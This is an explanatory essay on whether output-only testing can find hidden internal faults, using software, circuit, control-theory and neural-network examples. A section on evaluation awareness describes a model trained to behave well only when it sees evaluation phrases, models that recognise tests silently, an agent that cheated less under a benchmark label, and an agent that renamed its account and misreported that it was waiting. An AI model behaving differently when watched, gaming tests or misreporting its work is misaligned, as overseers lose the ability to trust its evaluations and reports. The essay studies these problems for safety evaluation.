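# Whether behavioural evaluation can detect internal faults that never affect a system's outputs

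## What is an internal fault, and when does it leave outputs unchanged?

Behavioural evaluation, or black-box testing, judges a system only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. A teacher does this when checking a calculator by typing in sums, as does a company that gives a language model exam questions and counts the right answers. White-box methods read or change the system's internals, such as its code or the numbers inside a neural network. CeSIA's *Evaluation Techniques*, part of a textbook on AI safety, distinguishes what a model does from how it does it, and says that the vast majority of AI evaluations look only at what the model does.

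A system can go wrong internally without giving a wrong output. A program may compute a wrong number halfway through and still return the right answer, and a language model may have a damaged weight (one of the numbers it learned in training) and still write the same sentence. Hardware and software engineers have long studied whether output tests can detect such defects, and the terms they developed also apply to AI.

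### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates three things that people loosely call errors. A *failure* is an event in which the system delivers something other than the service it should. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. Because "error" is the word most likely to mislead, "erroneous state" is a safer name for a wrong internal value or condition that arises while the system runs. A fault, such as a mistyped line of code, a wrong weight or a bad design, may exist before anything runs.

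A fault often corrupts a system's state without causing a failure. Avižienis and colleagues divide that state into an external part, which the user can perceive, and an internal part, which the user cannot. A fault usually corrupts the internal part first. The corruption may go no further because a spare component or a second copy of the data supplies the right value, because no later step uses the corrupted value, or because a later step overwrites it. Designers may add such redundancy for safety, but it can also be accidental, and Avižienis and colleagues remark that it is hard to build a system with none at all. *Masking* is the general term for cancelling an erroneous state before it reaches the output.

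### When a test exposes a fault

A test exposes a fault in a program only if three things happen in order. The input must make the faulty part run (execution), running it must leave the program's data in a wrong state (infection), and the wrong state must survive every later step until it changes the output (propagation). If any of these doesn't happen, the program gives the right output despite the fault. Voas and Miller set out these conditions in the early 1990s in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*.

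*PIE* (Voas, 1992) introduces a technique for estimating how often the three conditions, propagation, infection and execution, are met, and takes its name from their initials. To estimate execution, a tester runs the program on random inputs and counts how often a given line runs. For infection, the tester alters the line slightly and counts how often the program's data then differ. For propagation, the tester halts the program just after the line, overwrites a variable with a random value, lets the program continue and counts how often the output changes. Multiplying the three estimated probabilities gives a rough chance that one random test would expose a fault on that line. For example, if the line runs in half of all tests, 34.5% of those runs corrupt the data, and the corruption reaches the output in 30% of the corrupted runs, the chance is about 5% per test.

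Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, illustrate the conditions with a short program that runs, in essence, like this:

```
int f(int x) {
    x = 3 * x;               // should be: x = 2 + x
    if (x > 0) x = x % 4;    // remainder after division by 4
    else       x = x + 1;
    return x;
}
```

The programmer should have added 2 and has multiplied by 3 instead.

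| Input | After the faulty line | After the correct line | Faulty program returns | Correct program returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Input 4 exposes the fault because the faulty line gives 12 instead of 6, and these leave different remainders (0 and 2) when divided by 4. With input 5, the line gives 15 instead of 7, which is an erroneous state, but the test passes because both numbers leave remainder 3. Input 1 produces no erroneous state, since 3 times 1 and 2 plus 1 both equal 3. Jahangirova and colleagues use "coincidental correctness" for any case where a faulty line runs and the output is still right, and "failed error propagation" only for cases where the line has also corrupted the data, as with input 5.

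After the faulty line, the two versions differ by 3x − (x + 2), which is 2(x − 1). They leave the same remainder exactly when 4 divides that difference, so every odd positive input hides the fault and every even one exposes it, setting aside numbers too large for the machine's integers. Ten positive inputs drawn at random will almost certainly expose the fault, since the chance that all ten are odd is about one in a thousand, but a tester who tries only 1, 5, 9 and 13 will miss it. The fault can stay hidden because the remainder operation reduces a huge range of numbers to four values. Voas and Miller warn programmers to take special care with operations of this type.

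A check placed directly after the faulty line would catch the fault on input 5, because the value there is 15 instead of 7. But the check requires an *internal specification*, a statement of how the internals should work, which here is that the value should be x + 2. Without one, nobody can call an internal value wrong. The corrected line supplies the specification for this program. A specification is much harder to get for a trained neural network, because nobody wrote its weights by hand.

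The chain looks similar in a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers called *activations*, and ends with a score for every possible next token. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in the activations or weights of three openly available models while the models worked through 13 sets of tasks. The models always picked the top-scoring token, so any change in the text had to come from the flip. Picking the top token can hide a corrupted activation, much as taking the remainder hides the difference between 15 and 7. If the same token still scores highest, the rest of the text continues as before, unless the flip also damaged the stored context that the model reuses at later steps. A flipped weight stays wrong and disturbs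 every later step, so it has many more chances to change a token.

Models in everyday use often pick the next token at random, with probabilities computed from the scores. A small change in the scores then changes how often each reply appears, so "the output did not change" means that these frequencies stayed the same over many runs.

### Three meanings of "never affects outputs"

Someone who says a fault never affects outputs may be describing a single run. In that run, as with input 5, the fault produced an erroneous state, but masking removed it before it could affect the output. This doesn't show whether the fault will affect the output of the next run.

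Or the claim may be that no test so far has shown the fault, although some untested input would. Such a fault is *dormant*. The fault in the little program is dormant for the tester who tried 1, 5, 9 and 13, but input 4 would reveal it. (Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant whenever it is producing no error, so by their definition input 5 would already activate it.) A fault can stay dormant for a long time. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults left in large, complex software take effect only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which are rare and hard to reproduce.

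The strongest claim about a fault is that it would not change the output for any input, as long as the system stays as it is. Such a fault is *output-neutral*. For example, if the 4 is replaced with a 2 in both the faulty and the correct program, their values after the faulty line differ by 2(x − 1). This difference is always even, so for positive inputs both programs return the same remainder. If the faulty program only ever receives positive numbers, no test of its outputs can distinguish it from the correct one, even though input 5 still produces an intermediate value of 15 instead of 7. The fault is output-neutral only for that range of inputs and only while the program is unaltered. If zero is allowed, the faulty program returns 1 where the correct one returns 0. If a programmer later changes the 2 back to a 4, the program returns wrong answers for half of the positive inputs because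 of a line the programmer never touched.

Whether behavioural evaluation can detect such a fault therefore depends on which of these cases is meant. If a fault is masked in one run, a tester can still find it by trying other inputs. Output tests can also detect a dormant fault, though finding the right input may take more tests than anyone can run. A tester who sees only outputs cannot detect an output-neutral fault.

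Under some definitions, a defect that never affects outputs is not a fault. Jahangirova and colleagues call something an error only if it produces a wrong output in at least one execution, and they conclude that output checks can eventually detect every fault. Avižienis and colleagues define an error as something that *may* lead to a failure, which suggests a similar view. Whether a defect that never affects outputs should be called a fault depends on what harm it could still do.

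### What counts as an output

Whether a fault leaves outputs unchanged depends on where the tester looks. A software testing lecture from George Mason University adds a fourth condition to execution, infection and propagation: the tester must observe at least some of what is wrong. Jahangirova and colleagues give a variant of their program that returns only whether the final number is zero or more. Input 4 now passes because 0 and 2 both give "true", but a check on the number itself just before the program returns would still fail. The answer also depends on where the system ends. If one function passes a wrong result to the next and the mistake disappears before the whole program finishes, the wrong result was an output of the function but not of the program.

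Avižienis and colleagues distinguish errors of content from errors of timing. A fault that merely slows a program down therefore changes the output only for a tester who measures running time.

Whether a fault in a language model changes the output depends on what counts as output. Huang and colleagues ran multiple-choice tests in which only the first token of the reply determined whether the answer was correct. The score therefore did not reflect any changes to the later text, and bit flips at later steps barely changed the accuracy. On one reasoning test with Microsoft's Phi model, it moved from 82.82% to 82.71%, a difference they attributed to noise in extracting the answers. A fault might also lower the probability of the right answer from 90% to 60% while that answer stays the most likely, or spoil a step in the model's written reasoning but leave the reply correct. Only an evaluator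 who can read the probabilities or the reasoning could see these changes.

The choice matters more for agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms fault, error and failure to such runs. One of its examples is an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. That run failed by any standard, but if the other colleague had replied with the location, the agent could have finished the task with the account still renamed.

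Wang and colleagues handle such cases by specifying each task's permitted actions, and the conditions that must hold throughout, along with its goal. A run can then reach the goal and still count as a failure. One of the 96 runs they recorded had a correct final answer but a purely procedural failure, and they left it out of their outcome statistics.

### What each level of access shows

How much an evaluator can treat as output depends on what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, a division borrowed from security and software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives the evaluator the whole model, including its weights, activations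 and gradients (which measure how much a result would change if each internal number changed slightly), and the ability to train it further. The paper adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for resources such as training data, documentation and source code.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what each level of access includes in practice. Black-box access covers the model's replies and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds token probabilities and some activations, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator change the activations as well as read them.

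An evaluator with black-box access who asks the question once will probably miss the fault that lowers the right answer's probability from 90% to 60%, because the model will probably still answer correctly. Asking a hundred times would reveal the drop, if the model draws its tokens at random and the evaluator knows the earlier rate. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability directly. If the fault doesn't change the probabilities, only an evaluator who can see the activations or weights and knows what they should have been could detect it.

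Authors disagree on what the access labels mean. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator, typically a company running another firm's model, who has the logs, prompts and tool-use records around the model but none of its internals. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues count its simpler form as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. A report that a model passed a "grey-box" evaluation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluators had access to. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties in January 2026 still depended on the developer's discretion and often had only black-box access.

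## Can any test of outputs find a fault that changes none of them?

A short proof shows that no test of outputs can find a fault that never changes them. But many faults that seem undetectable do change outputs, and an untried input or a closer look at the output would reveal them.

### Why equal outputs mean equal verdicts

Suppose two systems, one sound and one faulty, return the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. A tester sends an input, uses the output to choose the next input, and after some number of rounds announces a pass or a fail.

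The tester chooses the first input before seeing any output, so both systems receive the same input and return the same output. The tester then chooses the second input based on a record that is the same for both systems, so the second inputs and outputs also match. The same reasoning applies to every later round, which makes the two final records identical. Since the verdict depends only on the record, either both systems pass or both fail.

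The argument also covers language models that pick their tokens at random, as long as both systems give each possible reply with the same probability after any given exchange. The probability of a whole record is a product:

```
P(record) = product over all rounds of
              P(tester sends this input, given the record so far)
            × P(system gives this output, given the record and the input)
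```

Every factor has the same value for both systems, so both have the same chance of passing. Repeating the test a million times would only estimate that shared chance very precisely for each system.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that does no reasoning and only looks up a suitable reply in a table of every possible input. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) applies the example to present-day AI. A system that reasons its way to its answers can have the same outputs as one that has memorised them, and then no behavioural test can tell them apart. Nobody could build the full table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The argument only needs the table to be possible in principle, but the number of prompts also makes it impossible to test a language model on every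 input.

Whether the table is faulty depends on what was specified about its internal workings. If a buyer asked only for right answers, the table meets the specification. Konigsberg is criticising researchers who take a high score as evidence of reasoning or understanding, and the table is a counterexample to that inference.

### What the proof assumes

In the proof, "output" means everything the tester records, including running time if the tester measures it. The proof also requires the outputs to match on every sequence of inputs from the same starting point, including sequences nobody has tried.

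The proof also applies only if both systems are left unmodified. A tester who disconnects a component, retrains the model or overwrites an intermediate value has made a new system, and the proof doesn't cover its outputs.

Finally, the verdict must be based only on the recorded outputs. People seldom judge each other on such limited evidence. Konigsberg points out that when someone reports being in pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which they learned what pain is. Similarly, an engineer who has read a system's design may correctly suspect a fault that no output shows, but the evidence for it comes from the design.

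### A circuit with a fault that no settled output shows

Digital circuits are small enough for a tester to try every input, so the condition "on every input" can be checked directly. *Basic test concepts*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Porto, gives an example with three inputs, each 0 or 1:

```
F = (A and not C) or (B and C) or (A and B)
```

The circuit is a multiplexer, a switch between two signals. When C is 0, the output F copies A, and when C is 1, it copies B. The first two terms are enough to do this. Now suppose the wire carrying the third term, A AND B, is stuck at 0.

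| A | B | C | A and not C | B and C | A and B (correct) | F, sound circuit | F, third term stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

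The stuck wire has a wrong value only in the last two rows, where A and B are both 1. In those rows, either "A and not C" is 1 (when C is 0) or "B and C" is 1 (when C is 1). An OR gate outputs 1 whenever any of its inputs is 1, so the wrong value never changes the output.

The designer added the third term to fix a timing problem. The circuit computes "not C" with an inverter, which takes a moment to respond. Suppose A and B are both 1 and C falls from 1 to 0. "B and C" drops to 0 at once, but "not C" has not yet risen, so "A and not C" is still 0 for an instant. Without the third term, F briefly dips to 0 when it should stay at 1, which engineers call a glitch. The third term prevents this by keeping the OR gate's output at 1 while A and B are both 1.

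If the third term is stuck, the glitch returns and the fault becomes detectable. The tester sets A and B to 1, switches C from 1 to 0 and watches F with an instrument fast enough to catch the dip. Switching C from 0 to 1 produces no dip, because the slow inverter keeps "A and not C" at 1 slightly too long and F stays at 1. The test therefore needs both inputs in the right order, and none of the eight settled readings in the table can detect the fault.

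The equivalence proof still holds because the two circuits' outputs were never identical over time. They match only if the tester waits for the circuit to settle. Whether the glitch matters depends on what is connected to F. A lamp would not visibly flicker, but a counter that advances on every pulse could end up with the wrong total.

### An internal state that grows while the output stays normal

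Control engineers have an exact mathematical test for whether a system's outputs reveal its internal state. Consider a machine with two internal quantities, x1 and x2, an input u that an operator sets, and one sensor reading y:

```
x1' = -x1 + u
x2' = x2
y   = x1
```

The prime marks a rate of change. If the operator holds u steady, x1 moves towards u and settles there. The quantity x2 changes at a rate equal to its own value, so it stays at 0 if it starts at exactly 0 and otherwise grows exponentially. Suppose the internal specification requires x2 to be 0, and a small disturbance has left it at 0.001.

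A system is *observable* if a record of its inputs and outputs over some stretch of time always determines the state it started in. To check this, an engineer writes down how the output and its rate of change depend on the state. The output is 1 times x1 plus 0 times x2, which gives the row [1 0]. Its rate of change is -x1 + u. The tester knows u, so only the part that depends on the state counts, which gives the row [-1 0]. Together the rows form the observability matrix:

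```
O = [  1   0 ]
    [ -1   0 ]
```

The rank of a matrix is the number of rows that are independent of each other. Here the bottom row is the top row times -1, so the rank is 1, but recovering two unknown quantities takes a rank of 2. The column of zeros belongs to x2. Measuring how the rate of change changes would add another row, [1 0], but no new information. In general, a linear system with n internal quantities needs n rows per sensor, and further rows never raise the rank.

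If x1 starts at 0 and the operator sets u to 1, the equations give y = 1 - e^(-t) and x2 = 0.001 × e^t.

| Time t | Output y | x2 if it starts at 0 | x2 if it starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0 | 22.0 |

By t = 10 the disturbance has grown about 22,000-fold, but the sensor reading is the same as on a healthy machine. Changing u doesn't reveal the disturbance, because u does not appear in the equation for x2.

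A hidden state can be stable. If the second equation were x2' = -x2, the sensor would still miss x2, but the disturbance would fade on its own. Control engineers call a system *detectable* if every part of its state that the outputs don't reveal fades like this. The machine with x2' = x2 is neither observable nor detectable.

The result depends on x2 having exactly no influence on the sensor. If x2 has even a slight influence, so that y = x1 + 0.0001 × x2, the rows become [1 0.0001] and [-1 0.0001]. These are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. At t = 10 the x2 term adds only 0.002 to a reading of about 1, which is too little for a sensor accurate to 1% to detect. At t = 20 it adds about 49. The rank shows only whether the outputs contain the information. Finding the fault also requires a precise enough instrument and a long enough test.

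### How much a clean test record proves about dormant faults

A dormant fault changes the output on some input that nobody has tested, so the equivalence proof does not apply to it. Whether further testing finds the fault depends on whether the tests happen to include such an input.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same mix as real use. Each test passes with probability 1 - p, so all n pass with probability (1 - p)^n. To get a limit at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

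```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) ≈ -3.0
p ≈ 3/n          (because ln(1 - p) ≈ -p when p is small)
```

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n passes would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With n = 10,000 the limit is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 uses. For a system with 100 million uses a day, that means up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million passed tests, as many as three days of real use.

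Random tests can easily miss a fault with a rare trigger. If one input in ten million sets it off, 10,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of including such an input, while users sending 100 million inputs a day would set it off about ten times a day. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it at will, so the failure rate under ordinary use doesn't measure the danger. Testers can improve their chances by searching where they expect faults, but a sample chosen this way no longer supports the 3/n limit on the failure rate.

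The limit also requires that the tests be independent, that the tester recognise every failure and that the system stay unchanged. The hardest condition to meet is that the tests have the same mix of inputs as real use. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests, so the limit becomes 3k/n. With k = 10 and 10,000 passed tests, the limit rises to 300,000 failures a day in the same example. If some inputs occur in use but never in the tests, no k is large enough, and passing every test sets no limit on failures from those inputs.

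### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

Tests of language models often look different from real use. The prompts may follow a standard format, the tools may be simulated, or the system prompt may mention a benchmark. If a model's behaviour depends on such signs, running more tests that contain them will not show how it behaves in real use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this worry into a theorem. "Alignment" here means that a model follows the intended norms in every situation, whether or not anyone is testing it. The theorem compares hypotheses about a model, each of which specifies how the model would behave after every possible exchange. It makes three assumptions:

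- The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of exchanges.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on signs of a test.
- At least two hypotheses agree on every exchange in the evaluator's set and disagree on some exchange outside it.

Therefore, no behavioural test confined to that set can determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The proof is the same product argument, applied only to the exchanges that the evaluator observes. Both hypotheses make the same predictions for these exchanges, so every record has the same probability under both.

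The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. A tester cannot distinguish two hypotheses that agree on every input tested, whether they differ elsewhere because of signs of a test or because of any other untested input. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, and it concerns dormant faults, since the hypotheses do differ in some outputs. The dependence on signs of a test matters in practice because a larger random sample helps to find an ordinary dormant fault, but if a model behaves well whenever a certain sign is present, ten million tests that all carry the sign are no better than ten thousand.

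A further result limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I be the mutual information between the signs a model receives and its actual situation, test or use. I measures how much the signs reveal about the situation, from 0 for nothing to about 0.69 for everything when both situations are equally likely. The probability of any action can differ between test and use by at most the square root of 2I. The difference must therefore be zero if the signs reveal nothing, but it can be large even if they reveal only a little. For example, if the signs allow a correct guess 57% of the time, I is about 0.01 and the limit is 0.14, so a harmful action could be up to 14 percentage points more common in use than in the tests.

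Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time outside the tests. The first agent's policy is always to avoid the lava. The second takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they are not. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of cases and the second in 0.008%. Outside the tests, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. An evaluator who treated the second agent's test episodes, with their eight failures, as a random sample of its behaviour would have put a 95% upper limit of about 0.014% on its failure rate. The actual rate outside the tests was more than 3,000 times that limit.

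The same paper then builds such a switch into a real language model, Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B. Each training prompt appeared once after a fixed text announcing an evaluation, with "refuse" as the correct label, and once after a fixed text announcing real use, with "comply" as the correct label. About 1,500 examples were enough. On new prompts the model gave the correct label every time in both settings, so an evaluator who always used the evaluation text would have seen only refusals.

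When Santos-Grueiro reworded the two texts but kept their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid label in two-thirds of the cases and chose "comply" just once. The switch depended on the exact training phrases, not on their meaning. Santos-Grueiro takes the drop as a further sign that testers can learn little about a model's underlying policy from test results. The drop also suggests that a tester could have caught this particular model by changing the wording.

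The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a model when the training data reward it. Santos-Grueiro goes further and argues that a preference for simple solutions in training cannot be relied on to prevent such switches. The evidence for this is thin, because the data directly rewarded switching. The experiment doesn't show how often a switch would arise in a model that wasn't trained to have one.

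### How often current models suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* usually means a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro uses the term more broadly, for any dependence of behaviour on signs of a test, including accidental dependence such as the Llama model's reliance on fixed phrases.

Current models very often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and neither necessarily changes what the model does.

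Counting what models write about tests can also miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Researchers can also look for unspoken suspicion in a model's activations. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5.2 and linked suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed.

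Two experiments from November 2026 measured changes in behaviour, with different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test that tempted models to cheat. The line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With it, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, as peralice warns. It comes from a couple of days' work and a single environment, and peralice picked the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier trials. If the effect is real, a test with such a line would understate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

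Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests at OpenAI with how they handled similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for the correct purpose and an incorrect one. The gap was largest for the models that most often named a wrong purpose. This may help explain why peralice's single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

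The 3/n limit is unreliable if a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Tests exaggerate the danger if the model behaves worse in them, but the limit can be far too low if it behaves better, and a clean record doesn't show which case applies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as an issue for fixed sets of tests, and describes monitoring of real use alongside them. A developer can avoid the mismatch by reviewing a random sample of real conversations, if the model can't tell which ones will be reviewed. The 3/n limit then applies to that period of use, as long as the reviewers recognise the failures they read. However, the review finds failures only after users have met them.

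## How do faults stay hidden, and how often?

The wrong multiplication in the Java function stayed hidden because a later step reduced many numbers to a few. The multiplexer's stuck wire stayed hidden because two other terms already produced the right value. In neural networks, a fault can also stay hidden because later layers make up for part of what an earlier layer failed to supply. Researchers have measured all three mechanisms, mostly by breaking something on purpose and counting how often the output stays right.

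### Different states, same output

When nothing else corrects an erroneous state, it can disappear only if some later step turns it and the correct state into the same value. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2022), in *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability*, use the term *collision* for this. To estimate how prone a program is to collisions, they use *squeeziness*, the amount of information that the program loses between its input and its output. Information here means entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers it takes to pin down a value. For a deterministic program:

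```
H(X)        = - sum over x of  p(x) × log2 p(x)
Squeeziness = H(input) - H(output)
```

Their example is a program that multiplies two dice. There are 36 equally likely pairs, so the input entropy is log2(36), or 5.17 bits. The program can return only 18 different products. Five of them (1, 9, 16, 25 and 36) come from one pair each, ten come from two pairs, one (the 4) comes from three, and two (6 and 12) come from four:

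```
H(output) =  5 × (1/36) × log2(36)
          + 10 × (2/36) × log2(18)
          +  1 × (3/36) × log2(12)
          +  2 × (4/36) × log2(9)
          = 4.04 bits

Squeeziness = 5.17 - 4.04 = 1.13 bits
```

Dividing by the input entropy gives the *normalised* squeeziness, here 0.22, which allows comparisons between programs with different numbers of possible inputs.

The probability of masking depends on the fault as well as on squeeziness. Multiplying the two dice has the same squeeziness whichever fault comes before it, but it masks some faults more often than others. If a fault swaps the dice before the multiplication, the pair is wrong whenever the dice differ, but the product is always right. If the fault instead adds 1 to the first die, the product is always wrong. If it replaces the pair with a different one at random, the product is still right about 4% of the time.

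Averaged over many faults, though, information loss predicts masking well. In *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014) ran 7,140,000 tests and found masking in about one in ten. Two of their five measures of information loss had a rank correlation with masking close to 0.95, where 1 would mean identical ordering. The number of programs is 30 in the published abstract, but Clark gave it as 20 in a talk of the same title, where he reported correlations of 0.956 for information loss along a single path through the program and 0.699 for loss after a given statement.

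Those measures require the tester to know where the fault is. Patel and colleagues got a correlation of about 0.77 using the squeeziness of the whole program, which can be calculated from inputs and outputs alone. Their 18 C programs totalled fewer than 700 lines. They had to leave out another 113 programs, either because their tool could not produce usable faulty versions or because the programs took too long to run.

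Correlations from such small programs do not give a masking rate for a language model, but a great many of a model's internal states must collide, meaning that they lead to the same token. A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, while the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits. The difference between these figures is not the model's squeeziness, because the activations never use the layer's full capacity.

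A model's written reasoning can also contain errors that never reach the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 pieces of model reasoning that contained an error but still ended in the right answer. In seven, the model made a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the conclusion. In another seven, the error was in a side claim. In eight, the error was in an exploratory line of thought, or the model corrected it before concluding. Only two answers lacked a valid argument and were right by luck. Because the selection included only right answers, these counts can't be used to estimate how often errors stay hidden.

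### Duplicates that cover for a broken part

Engineers often hide faults deliberately, by running three copies of a component and taking the majority answer. If one copy is broken and the other two are right, the vote is right too, and a tester who sees only the vote can't tell that anything is broken. If each copy fails independently on a fraction p of inputs, the vote can go wrong only when at least two fail together:

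```
P(at least two of three fail) = 3p²(1 - p) + p³
                              ≈ 0.0003  for p = 0.01
```

However, separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 48 versions written by AI coding agents, each run on a million inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, or 3.7 times as many.

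A vote would still have hidden most of the worst version's failures. Only 429 inputs caused more than one version to fail, so the worst version must have failed alone on at least 10,040 inputs. A vote among it and any two other versions would have returned the right answer on all of those.

Neural networks can develop backup components that nobody designed. An *attention head* is a small component that moves information between positions in the text. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, three heads supply the right name in a standard sentence-completion task, and eight known backup heads can take over from them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads by how much removing each one worsens the result. With the three main heads in place, a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the heads are instead ranked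 by how much their importance grows after the three main heads are removed, the figure is 94%. A fault in a backup head would therefore be hard to see in the output as long as the main heads work.

### When later layers make up for a missing one

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, by replacing each layer's output with its output for a different prompt. They used 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. Each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its token scores, so it is possible to calculate how far the leading token's score should fall if the other layers' outputs stay the same.

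The score fell much less than that. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. Part of it came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally push the leading token's score down and now pushed less. They describe perfect repair with a toy model, in which u is the input, x is the early layer's contribution (normally equal to u) and f is the response of the later layers:

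```
y = x + f(x, u)      f = 0 if x = u,  otherwise f = u
```

If x is forced to 0, y still equals u, so the damage does not change the output. Repair in the real model is only partial, so the scores still change somewhat, but the text may stay the same. Suppose the removed layer added 2 points to the score of a token that leads by 1 point. With 70% repair, the token loses only 0.6 points of its lead and still ranks first. Without repair, another token would overtake it.

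The 70% is an average from one model on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary training text. They define *self-repair* as the difference between the expected and the actual drop in the correct token's score. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

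Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, in which the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before computing the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. Given this mix of causes, Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that were judging statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed their signal by degrees. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer favours either answer, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution E of a later unit then follows roughly a straight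 line:

```
E(λ) = own + γ × λ
```

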